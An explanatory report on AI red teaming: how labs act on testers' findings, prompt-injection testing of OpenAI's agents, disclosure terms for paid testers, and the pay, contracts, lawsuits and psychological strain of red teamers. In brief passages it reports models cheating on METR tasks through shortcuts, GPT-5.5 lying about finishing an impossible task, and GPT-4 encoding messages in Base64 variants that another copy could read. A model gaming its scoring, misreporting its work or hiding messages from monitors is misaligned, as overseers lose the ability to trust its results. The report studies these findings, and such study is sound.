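Agents make grading harder because they can earn a good score by cheating. When METR measured GPT-5.4, it first estimated from automatic scoring that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

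### What the lab does with the findings

After the hand-over, OpenAI's staff first ask whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If there is no policy, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the lab may disagree about what is acceptable, in which case the lab decides.

Next the lab tries to turn findings into tests it can easily repeat. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like the ones the red teamers had written. It also used GPT-4 as a classifier to check that the language model in front of the image generator either refused each bad request or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy. Red teamers testing GPT-4 itself found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and numbers. OpenAI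 then built evaluations of whether one copy of the model could encode a message for another to read.

These tests stay in use after the engagement ends. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so a red teamer's work on one model can protect a later one. This reuse can also make the red teamer less necessary, since software can repeat the attack.

Finding a weakness doesn't always lead the lab to change the model. In the biological campaigns on GPT-5.5, experts who persisted long enough got the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the full set of protections at launch blocked every severe jailbreak that the campaigns had identified and verified, though it doesn't say who did the verifying. This is a reasonable way to build a defence, but the model may still give the answer if someone gets past the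 classifier.

OpenAI documented its response to outside advice more fully for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. To estimate the worst case, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible, and it asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Ordinary red teaming reports rarely include this detail, so readers usually can't tell which findings the lab ignored.

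Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign tests a model at one moment, and the model may change afterwards. They also warn that, besides its cost, the work may harm the people who do it. A report on a successful jailbreak could help the people it warns about, so the lab has to control who reads it. A lab can run every stage of an engagement well without thresholds set by someone outside the lab or ways to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers, but Ahmad and colleagues say red teaming needs both.

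### ControlPlane's account of four products

ControlPlane's case study on Torin van den Bulk's work for OpenAI describes the process from a tester's perspective. He began with live access to unfinished model versions, and the testing changed as OpenAI added protections against the problems testers had found. The work covered attempts to override a model's instructions, unsafe use of tools, leaks of private information, and misuse of GPT-4o's voice features.

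Testers attacked Operator on a simulated desktop with fake emails and websites, so they could see whether an attack worked without harming anyone. After early attacks succeeded, OpenAI built a monitor to detect prompt injections. ControlPlane reports that the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, rose from 79% to 99% on a set of 77 attacks, which works out to 61 caught before and 76 after. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were genuine, reached 90%. The fix was quick and useful, but 77 attacks are a small sample, and criminals may later use attacks the testers did not think of.

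Attacks on Deep Research initially succeeded up to 10% of the time and later never succeeded in the scenarios tested. ControlPlane says some of the fixes came after the launch, so early customers may have had a weaker product than the one in the final tests.

The case study doesn't give the engagement's hours, dates, contract or team size for most of the products. It fits the white paper's description well, but it isn't independent confirmation because so many of its figures come from OpenAI's system cards.

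### A bulk order for prompts

A lab that wants thousands of graded prompts runs a different kind of engagement, and Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker project is still the best public guide to it. Workers on that project made about 120 attacks each on average, while the UK institute's experts spent six hours on one attack pattern for GPT-5.5.

An expert campaign needs a threat model and carefully chosen testers, while a bulk order needs a set of categories and enough workers to fill them. The expert may use several versions of a model and change tactics when something looks promising. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a data-labelling interface instead "funnels testers into specific tasks" to produce more structured data. Structured data suits training, where the lab needs every row in the same format, but a worker who notices something odd may have nowhere to record it.

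The ratings also serve a different purpose. In an expert campaign, a high rating flags a conversation that someone at the lab should read, while in a bulk order the ratings are mainly used to train a model or a classifier, and nobody may ever look at a given conversation again. Quality control therefore matters more in bulk work than any one discovery, and workers don't need to know what the lab did with the results.

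The boundary between expert red teaming and data work isn't always clear. The GPT-5.5 campaigns used experts, but the experts worked from set prompts and rubrics, much as data workers do. Labs have an incentive to work this way because they can count the results and compare them with those from the last release.

### What a paid tester may say

OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and individual red teamers or suppliers to other labs may have different terms. Under one excerpt, the assessor can use its work for noncommercial research or teaching. It can't reveal confidential information without written permission, and it must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the output of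 any model that isn't public on the proposed publication date.

Testers can therefore publish much more after the launch. But the definition also covers unreleased versions and snapshots of a model, and the helpful-only versions that testers use are normally never released to the public. On a plain reading, what a tester learns from any of these stays confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. The helpful-only versions also give the clearest evidence of what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A different excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

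OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It cites METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1, all published after such a review. Still, a right to approve a report is stronger than a right to correct mistakes in it. The ban on commercial use might also explain why ControlPlane, which was advertising its services, relied so heavily on OpenAI's published figures, but ControlPlane doesn't say what it signed.

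HackerOne, which sells programmes for reporting security flaws, wants AI to adopt computer security's "default to disclosure" for flaws that independent evaluators find, though it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Some secrecy is sensible when a finding is dangerous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends documenting methods, configurations and uncertainty but withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Researchers who test models uninvited have no testing contract to obey, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats.

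SecureBio has published the terms it works under, which build on a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It sends a report to the lab before publication, and the lab can mark confidential business information for removal but can't remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and, when disclosure is appropriate, publishes its own report or statement alongside the lab's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If it leaves something out, it says whether the omission affects the conclusions.

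These terms are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right of written approval over any publication. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release and issued its own report on GPT-5.5, so it may have negotiated a different contract. The two sides may also never have seriously disagreed, in which case nobody knows whose rule would apply.

The final report may be the tester's own, a few paragraphs in the lab's system card, or both. In its 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much effort they spent, how they tried to draw out the behaviour and how they checked the result. OpenAI's paragraphs on the outside GPT-5.5 campaigns, written a month earlier, don't meet this standard. They omit the number of testers, hours and jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards withstood a week of intensive testing or only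 an afternoon of it.

### Does the lab's money affect the findings?

People who distrust paid testing usually worry that a firm will go easy on its client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the need for access also puts pressure on testers. Labs take part voluntarily and have most of the bargaining power, so a tester who wants access to a lab's next model has to stay on good terms with the lab. Bad publicity about a safety problem may also encourage labs to hide information and testers to soften their conclusions.

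I expect such softening would be hard to prove even if it were common, because the contract, the draft and the lab's comments are usually confidential. The closest thing to a comparison comes from GPT-5.5. The UK institute got past its cyber safeguards, while the campaigns that OpenAI organised ended with the final version blocking every verified severe jailbreak. But OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's attack, so the difference may only mean that the fixes worked, and it isn't evidence that paid testers were too gentle.

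In reply, OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results and argues that outside testing needs stable funding to survive. Critics of the current system partly agree on the need for stable funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading labs pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise says that financial independence requires separating who pays from who evaluates.

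OpenAI published unwelcome findings about GPT-5.5, as it did Apollo's doubts about Astra, which is some evidence in its favor. In the GPT-5.5 system card, Apollo reports that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Irregular, a commercial firm, judged that the model would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker. These findings are weaker evidence that OpenAI publishes every critical finding, since it had already rated the model's cyber capability as high and Irregular's opinion fitted that rating.

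A tester with too little access has to decide how to score the lab, a problem that no change in funding would solve. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* discusses whether an assessor should give a lab a bad score for withholding access or make its best guess. If the assessor guesses, a lab with something to hide benefits from sharing less. If the assessor marks the lab down, the score no longer reflects the actual risk, and the lab can tell its employees that the assessor has no idea what is going on. SecureBio's policy is to disclose which model versions it had access to and for how long, and to state publicly when that wasn't enough.

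## Who employs the red teamers, and on what terms?

Red teamers who do the same kind of testing may be a vendor's employees, agency workers, contractors on a work platform or experts hired for one engagement. Their contracts determine who owes them wages and health insurance, and what happens when the client no longer wants the work.

People can do similar work under different contracts. Chloe Agape, who helped train AI models for Scale AI, started as a contractor in November 2023, had a full-time hourly job by March 2024 and got a salaried one that June. She has sued Scale and the staffing agency HireArt over her pay, and she says she did similar work in all three positions, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

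Most of the public evidence is about data workers like Agape rather than people who only do red teaming, but the two groups overlap. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which represents such workers, lists trying to get harmful answers out of a model among their usual tasks. A platform's terms for data work are therefore a fair guide to its terms for red teaming, though a red teamer with rare skills may be able to ask for more.

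### Employees of a vendor

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor employs the red teamer directly, assigns the work, and pays a regular wage plus whatever benefits its other staff get. Specialist security firms probably employ many of their testers this way, because a firm that sells a private test suite needs people who know the suite well and will keep it secret. These firms rarely disclose what they pay.

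Gillespie and colleagues observe that people who red-team for their own company usually have the security of full employment but may be unable to refuse the work. Company norms or non-disclosure agreements may also stop them from raising concerns publicly. A vendor's employees are in much the same position, and their jobs also depend on the vendor keeping its clients.

Even permanent staff in the United States are mostly employed "at will", so either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. The main notice requirement is for mass layoffs, which large employers generally have to announce 60 days ahead.

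Vendors' employees in poorer countries may earn very little. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi, which employed people to label data and train AI systems for Meta. One of them, whom Arends calls Grace, earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax for shifts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Sama recorded her attendance, but she worked in Meta's software, and Meta's system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks.

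In April 2026 Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant after Meta ended the engagement. Meta maintained that Sama was the employer. Grace therefore had a legal employer and rights under Kenyan law, but no contract with Meta, whose decision ended her job.

### Agency workers

HireArt's *Leading AI Company Case Study* describes how the agency route worked at an unnamed AI data company in California. The company sells training data to machine-learning teams and has a large federal business supporting the US Air Force and Army. As it grew, it built up a large team of contractors. It first used another staffing company, Allegis Group, both to find workers and to act as their employer of record.

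HireArt says Allegis struggled to find people and that Populus Group, the Allegis subsidiary that managed the contractors, handled basic steps such as onboarding by hand. It also calls Populus's benefits "substandard and very expensive for labelers" and blames them for frustration and turnover. After replacing the earlier agency, HireArt brought in more than 2,650 contractors and, by its own account, saved the client $900,000 a year.

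This is an advertisement by the firm that won the business, and it includes no reply from Allegis or Populus. HireArt doesn't give the original cost or the period over which the 2,650 contractors joined. The saving averages about $340 per contractor, which is small compared with a year's wages. HireArt also reports an employee "NPS score" of 75.9%. A net promoter score is normally the percentage of people who would recommend something minus the percentage who would not, so this would be excellent, but HireArt doesn't say how many workers answered.

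Still, the case study shows how easily a company can replace its workers' legal employer. The client changed agencies because of recruitment, software and price. For a worker, this can mean a new health plan and payroll department while the job stays the same.

HireArt's job advertisement *AI Red Teaming Generalist*, reproduced on a job board, shows its pay and benefits more clearly. The client, again unnamed, is "a global leader in AI development" and may not be the company in the case study. The salary is $61,360 a year, or $29.50 an hour over the usual full-time year of 2,080 hours. The red teamer writes prompts that probe a model on sensitive subjects, ranks its answers, and documents what went wrong in text, images, video, audio and the behaviour of AI agents. Applicants must be able to work with graphic material.

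HireArt describes the job as entry-level and asks for a degree or equivalent writing experience. It also lists laboratory experience, penetration testing, suicide prevention and work with former extremists as "nice to have", but the advertisement doesn't offer extra pay for any of them. A client could therefore get some specialist knowledge at a generalist's wage, especially when specialists are short of other work.

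The benefits are much better than a platform contractor normally gets. HireArt subsidises health insurance, pays for disability and life insurance, and offers a retirement plan. The advertisement doesn't mention paid leave, severance or notice. It calls the job a full-time "ongoing contract position" with "the potential to extend", though a contract that might need extending presumably has an end date.

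The job is also closed to Californians, and HireArt gives no reason. California's wage rules are stricter than the federal ones, and workers have sued HireArt there, so the company may be trying to limit its legal risk. But the client may have had another reason.

An agency worker can lose the job through either company's decision, since the client can end the placement and the agency doesn't have to find another. Terms on leaving vary. *Scale AI fires an entire team months after Meta's $14.3-bn investment* (Paul, 2025) describes the dismissal of a team of more than a dozen contractors at Scale's US office who worked on improving chatbots' writing. Scale offered them four weeks' severance pay and health cover until the end of October, ten days after the report. It also invited them to join its work platform, Outlier, where they would have had no severance pay or health cover.

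### Independent contractors on platforms

A platform contractor has no legal employer unless a court or regulator decides that the worker should have been classified as an employee. The contractor chooses whether to accept a task, while the platform sets the rate, the instructions and often the time allowed.

Scale defended this arrangement in October 2026, after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries alleging that Outlier illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale called the claims unfounded, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, and said contributors know the rate before they accept a task. Rates depend on skills, location and the project, it said. Some projects use a tool that records time and screen activity, but Scale said contributors agree to this and switch the tool on themselves. Contributors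 who refuse presumably can't work on those projects.

Mercor, a rival of Scale, recruits through interviews with an AI system. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI models, follows a former journalist under the name Katya. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before starting. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Katya, who had been saving for the deposit on a flat, enjoyed the work and thought it paid well, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

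Contractors on such projects can't expect much notice. When Mercor ended a large project for Meta in November 2025, a spokesperson said the company always makes clear that the work is temporary. Ettinger, in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*, reports that Scale dropped more than 1,000 contractors by email and that some were cut off while typing. Scale's spokesperson said this "was not a layoff" because it affected only people on project-based work.

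### What platforms pay

Hourly rates on platforms depend mostly on expertise. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker who sued Scale, says the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). One Outlier worker reported $55 an hour, nearly twice the rate in HireArt's advertisement but without the benefits. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* found much higher advertised rates in October 2026. These are maximum rates for AI training in general, so they are a poor guide to what a typical red teamer earns.

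Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed in September 2025 that Mercor paid $95 an hour on average, while rivals such as Scale and Surge paid about $30. Two months later, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor closed a Meta project that had paid $21 an hour and offered workers a similar one at $16, telling them the new rate would bring steadier work. One contractor said colleagues had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to. Mercor called Business Insider's information inaccurate without saying which part.

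A high hourly rate at Mercor may not mean a high income. The company said it managed more than 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about $50 each per day, which is roughly half an hour's work at $95 an hour, or less than two and a half hours' work at $21. Many of the contractors must have had little or no work on a typical day, perhaps by choice.

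Unpaid time also lowers the real hourly rate. McKinney alleged that Scale reduced or withheld pay when a task ran over its time limit. A worker paid $40 for a task that is expected to take an hour earns under $27 an hour if it takes an hour and a half. This problem is especially likely in red teaming, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a way past a model's safeguards.

### Experts hired for one engagement

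Specialists such as biologists or security researchers may work for a lab for a few days or weeks. They are usually self-employed or remain employees of a university or consultancy, as Torin van den Bulk did at ControlPlane. The lab defines the scope, and the expert normally has a good deal of freedom within it. The work ends when the expert delivers the findings, so neither side expects notice. The lab can then decline to invite the expert again without dismissing anyone.

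Gillespie and colleagues write that labs sometimes repay outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". This can work well for a professor with a salary but not for people who need the work to pay their rent, so labs that rely on these rewards will mostly hear from experts with another income.

The table compares the usual terms, but individual contracts can differ.

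| | Vendor employee | Agency worker | Platform contractor | Expert for one engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal employer | The vendor | The agency | None, if the classification is correct | None, or the expert's regular employer |
| Who directs the work | The vendor, sometimes through the client's software | The client | The platform, through instructions, reviews and time limits | The lab or vendor sets the scope |
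| Pay | Wage or salary; about $230 a month for one Sama worker in Kenya | Wage or salary; $61,360 a year in HireArt's advertisement | By the hour or task; $16 and $21 an hour on two Mercor projects | A fee, credits or prestige |
| Benefits | The same as other staff | Whatever the agency offers; at HireArt, health, disability and life insurance and a retirement plan | Normally none | Normally none |
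| Notice | In the US, usually not required except for mass layoffs | Depends on the agency's terms; none stated by HireArt | Little or none | Agreed end date |
| Who can end the job | The vendor; the client by withdrawing its business | The agency; the client by ending the placement | The platform; the client by cancelling the project | Either side, under the contract |

### Why vendors choose these forms, and what workers gain

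Vendors need to hire quickly because a lab may want thousands of graded prompts at short notice and nothing the following month. After Katya lost her first project, Mercor sent her another offer on a Sunday evening. The induction call was set for 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. Few companies hire permanent staff that fast. Vendors also stay free to change who does the work. In the *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), the standard terms for customers who haven't negotiated their own, Scale AI says only that "Remote Workers" may perform part of some services.

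Independent contractors are also cheaper. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in social security and Medicare taxes, or about $4,700 a year on HireArt's advertised salary, and health insurance usually costs much more. A company that uses independent contractors pays neither, and it doesn't owe them overtime or pay for idle hours. Contractors have to pay for their own insurance and cover the employer's share of the taxes, so $29.50 an hour on a platform is worth considerably less than $29.50 an hour from an agency.

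Using agency workers doesn't bring the same saving, because someone still has to pay the taxes and benefits, and the agency charges for its services. The client gets less administration and some distance from the legal duties of an employer. But a court can treat both companies as joint employers, and both McKinney and Agape sued HireArt along with Scale. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that someone working directly for Meta would be well paid and protected from the harms of the job. That is plausible, but a company that had to offer those terms might hire far fewer people.

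Some workers prefer contingent work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, mostly lists complaints about low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of access, but it also finds that workers value flexible jobs that are easy to get. Platform work requires no commute or fixed hours, which matters to someone with small children or a disability. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes people with full-time jobs who do AI training in the evenings, as well as laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The lack of benefits is a minor problem for those with another job, but the laid-off professionals and graduates may rely on the platform for their whole income.

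Contingent jobs can also lead to better ones. Agape went from contractor to salaried employee in seven months. The job HireArt advertised gives people without a technical background a way into AI safety, although with no promise of a permanent job with the client.

### Misclassification in US law

Misclassification means treating workers as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees. According to Clarkson, California employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, while contractors have none of these rights. Courts look at how the work is actually done, so calling someone a contractor in the contract doesn't settle the matter.

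California uses what lawyers call the ABC test, which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice;
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
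- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Condition B, that the work falls outside the company's usual business, is hard for a data-labour company to meet because it sells the material its contractors produce. A platform can let people choose their own hours and still fail it. A lab that hires a self-employed security consultant for a week has a better case on A and C, but it would still have to argue that testing models isn't part of its usual business. That argument is getting harder to make as safety testing becomes routine before every release.

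Federal law is more favorable to companies. The Fair Labor Standards Act's minimum wage and overtime rules cover workers who depend economically on a company, but not those in business for themselves. In 2021 the Department of Labor adopted a rule for telling them apart with two main factors, the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The Biden administration replaced that with a six-factor rule in March 2024. In May 2025 the department stopped using the 2024 rule in its investigations, as Mondaq's *DOL Announces Enforcement Position On Independent Contractor Rule* reports, and revived a 2019 letter that treats workers on some online marketplaces as likely contractors. The letter concerned a service that refers workers to consumers, unlike Outlier, where Scale sells the finished data itself.

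On 19 November 2026 the Department of Labor announced a final independent contractor rule, which largely restores the 2021 version and is due to take effect on 22 January 2027. The department received about 16,500 comments on its proposal, according to National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026).

Under the new rule, the two main factors may support different classifications for a platform red teamer. Choosing one's own hours and projects, and being free to work for competitors, count towards contractor status. But *It's Final* (2026), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that being able to earn more only by working longer or faster generally counts towards employee status, and most platform workers have no other way to earn more.

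It is also uncertain whether rubrics count as employer control. The department doesn't normally count deadlines and quality standards, but it says detailed instructions on how, when or where to work may count, even if the company calls them quality standards. Platforms give their workers long instructions, so lawyers on both sides will be able to cite the department's position.

A specialist hired for one engagement is easier to classify, because a fixed end date and specialised skills that the company didn't teach both favour contractor status. The generalists who do most of the work have a stronger claim to be employees.

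The rule alone won't settle these questions. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* points out that state law still applies. A platform could therefore meet the department's standard and still lose a case under California law.

### The suits against Scale AI and the federal inquiry

McKinney filed his proposed class action in San Francisco in December 2024 against Scale, HireArt and Scale's top executives. He called Scale's control over its workers "Orwellian". According to King & Siegel, he alleged that its software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also accused Scale of giving workers too little time for work close to red teaming,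 which was to develop safeguards, including draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence. If he is right, the time limits that reduced workers' pay may also have made the safety training data worse.

Two more suits followed within weeks, one with similar wage claims and one over psychological harm to people who wrote disturbing prompts. Agape sued in May 2025, and her complaint covers her time as an employee as well as a contractor. She says that Scale's software didn't count the time she spent in meetings and on phone calls, that she got no meal or rest breaks, and that Scale discouraged her from recording overtime. If this is true, reclassifying every contractor as an employee wouldn't by itself ensure proper pay.

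Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that its teams worked hard to pay them fairly. It promised to "vigorously defend" itself against inaccurate claims.

On the day Agape sued, news came that the Department of Labor had closed its own investigation into whether Scale complied with the Fair Labor Standards Act. Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the inquiry had begun nearly a year earlier, under President Biden. The inquiry also covered HireArt and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. TechCrunch's *The Department of Labor just dropped its investigation into Scale AI* describes both as Scale's HR partners.

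Scale said it was "pleased with the update". The closure is weak evidence that its practices were lawful, because the department didn't publicly clear the company. The department closed the investigation eight days after announcing that it would stop applying the 2024 rule, so the policy change may have influenced the decision more than anything the investigators found. The closure had no effect on the private suits, which rest on California law.

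The McKinney case has since been settled. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and that the court has given preliminary approval. The settlement still needs final approval. The fund covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or an associated company, Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Agape worked from New York, so the fund may not cover her.

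The size of the fund is hard to judge without knowing how many people will share it. If 10,000 people shared it, each would get $1,250 on average before legal costs. Mercor said it paid its contractors more than the entire fund every nine days. A vendor could reasonably treat a settlement of this size as a cost of using contractors, and keep using them.

Similar suits continue against other companies. Clarkson's May 2025 suit against Surge AI includes claims over unpaid training and testing before workers could join a project (Dzieza, *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*). Mercor faced three class actions within seven months over its use of independent contractors (Futurism, *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*). In July 2026, another AI-training company faced a federal suit on behalf of thousands of college students and others (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform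 Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*). Scale's settlement sets no precedent for these cases, so each company can still argue that its workers are in business for themselves.

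## What does the work ask of red teamers, and what does it cost them?

Most of the lawsuits against AI data companies are about pay, but one of the 2025 suits against Scale AI is about what the workers had to read and write. The evidence on this part of the job comes from leaked instructions, workers' allegations and a few small studies. Researchers infer much of what they believe about red teamers from other occupations.

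### A contractor's working day

In April 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked training documents for contractors at Scale AI and Outlier. Workers wrote prompts in set categories of harm and graded the model's answers. Some prompts had to be harmful and others harmless. A lab needs both, because a model trained only on dangerous requests may learn to refuse every question on those subjects, including a nurse's question about overdoses.

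The documents told workers to apply the project's definition of harm, even where their own was different. This suits a lab that wants thousands of people to grade answers consistently. In 2022, Anthropic instead let its crowdworkers decide what was harmful. Under a fixed definition, workers will sometimes have to pass an answer that seems cruel or dangerous to them.

According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary of the complaint in the 2025 suit, one plaintiff in Texas had to find images that fitted a risk category such as sex crimes, then write questions about them as someone who wanted to commit the crime. She also marked graphic prompts and images "safe" or "unsafe". Another plaintiff says she answered questions from real people, some of whom wanted to end their lives. Workforce Bulletin, a blog for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, adds that some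 plaintiffs describe hours-long conversations with a model, which needed their full attention because it kept responding with follow-up questions. Nobody has proved these allegations in court, but the tasks resemble those in the leaked documents.

The pace can make this harder, and Steve McKinney also complains about it in his wage suit against Scale. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all of them described growing demands and less time for each task, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Someone paid by the task loses money if they take ten minutes to recover from an image.

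An employee's day can be more varied. One red teamer at a Chinese technology company told Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, that he reads about new threats, plans tests with colleagues, runs the attacks and writes a report for the relevant departments. But employees may also have to test for harm as someone else defines it. A red teamer at a social media company checked whether its AI produced words from a list, and his team's discussions didn't go beyond the list. An outside expert on a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat the terms.

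### Can a worker refuse?

Scale told Business Insider that it offers opt-outs and wellness support. Two workers said they could refuse a category only by leaving the project. Both accounts could be true if Scale counts leaving as opting out, but a worker who leaves isn't guaranteed another project.

Outlier's terms allow it to close a worker's account immediately, without notice and for any reason, and to delay payment during an investigation, according to Infobae's summary of an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. This doesn't show that Outlier has punished anyone for turning down disturbing tasks, but a worker who refuses one or wants to complain has to trust the company not to use these powers.

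The plaintiffs say this trust would have been misplaced. They allege that Scale didn't warn them about the content when it hired them, ignored requests for the therapy it had promised, and retaliated against people who raised concerns. HireArt at least warned applicants in its advertisement for a red teaming generalist that they would have to work with graphic material. Warning people before hiring them is easy, and it lets those who know they would cope badly turn down the job before they depend on the income.

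### Playing an abuser and watching one

Content moderators, who review what other people post online, also see violence and abuse all day. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming carries a further risk because red teamers help create the material. A red teamer may have to learn how white supremacists talk, adopt their language, get the model to produce similar language, document the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor".

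Pendse and colleagues think the harm comes from how people judge themselves afterwards. Someone who acts against their deeply held moral beliefs may feel guilt or shame, which psychologists call moral injury. Being good at the job may make this worse, since in interviews by Zhang and others that Pendse and colleagues cite, the more skilled red teamers felt worse about themselves because of the tactics they used and what they got the model to produce. However, the definition of moral injury that Pendse and colleagues use also covers witnessing such acts or failing to prevent them, so moderators can suffer it too.

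Their best evidence that committing violence is worse for people than seeing it comes from studies of American veterans. Several found that veterans who had killed people had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who hadn't, even after accounting for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD and higher rates of depression and anxiety. But red teamers know that nobody is being hurt, so these studies can't establish whether their work harms them in the same way.

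Pendse and colleagues try to close that gap with a virtual reality experiment. Slater and others repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. They replaced that person with a computer character. Participants knew she wasn't real and still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. The stress was weaker but still measurable when they could communicate with her only by text. This weaker result is probably more relevant to red teaming, which is mostly done in text. A stress reaction in a laboratory is also much milder than months of nightmares.

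Acting is a closer comparison in one respect, because actors also speak as people they are not. Pendse and colleagues describe performers who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees and developed similar symptoms in daily life. These individual cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

Most of the direct evidence about red teamers is testimony. Zhang's interviewees reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of being on guard. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done the work themselves, wrote in the Boston Globe that it "takes a deep emotional toll". By contrast, Anthropic measured the well-being of its 2022 crowdworkers and found that they felt positive about the tasks. The workers were free to choose what counted as harm, which may have helped, and people who disliked the work may have stopped doing it.

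I find the argument plausible, but Pendse and colleagues cite no study that compares red teamers' distress with that of moderators handling the same subjects. There is good reason to protect red teamers, but until there is such a study, there is little basis for saying that their job is more harmful than moderation.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues studied red teamers through their workplaces, interviewing 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They recruited participants through social networks and then referrals. The main interviews averaged 46 minutes. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been doing the work for under a year. Five were university researchers, only two worked for outsourcing firms and only two were women. The study can therefore identify problems in some organisations, but it can't show how common they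 are, and it provides little evidence about people on platforms like Outlier.

Several interviewees had low status at work. Red teams were usually smaller than blue teams, the people who defend the system and fix it. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the organisations brought in red teamers after the product was built, so a serious finding meant expensive repairs and a late release, and could make the red teamer unpopular for doing the job well. One interviewee said that by the fifth day of a test his boss was hinting that the blue team ought to win.

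Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced red teamer said that his firm gave some guidance in meetings but left people responsible for their own mental health. Colleagues supported each other informally, and one interviewee felt guilty about adding to his or her colleagues' distress. The strain was worst for people who worked with images and video, especially those who had to label graphic material for training.

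Software hasn't eased this burden much. Most of the red teamers hoped for better automated tools but didn't rely on the ones they had, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One researcher pointed out that people have to look at harmful content and label it before software can learn to recognise it and spare anyone the exposure. Pendse and colleagues suggest that if software takes over the familiar attacks, human red teamers may be left with the strangest and most disturbing ones.

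A woman who tested AI for an e-commerce company said her team was originally mostly men. Some were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography and moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave the task to them. By the time of the interview, she said, women did all of it, and managers assigned new female red teamers to it too.

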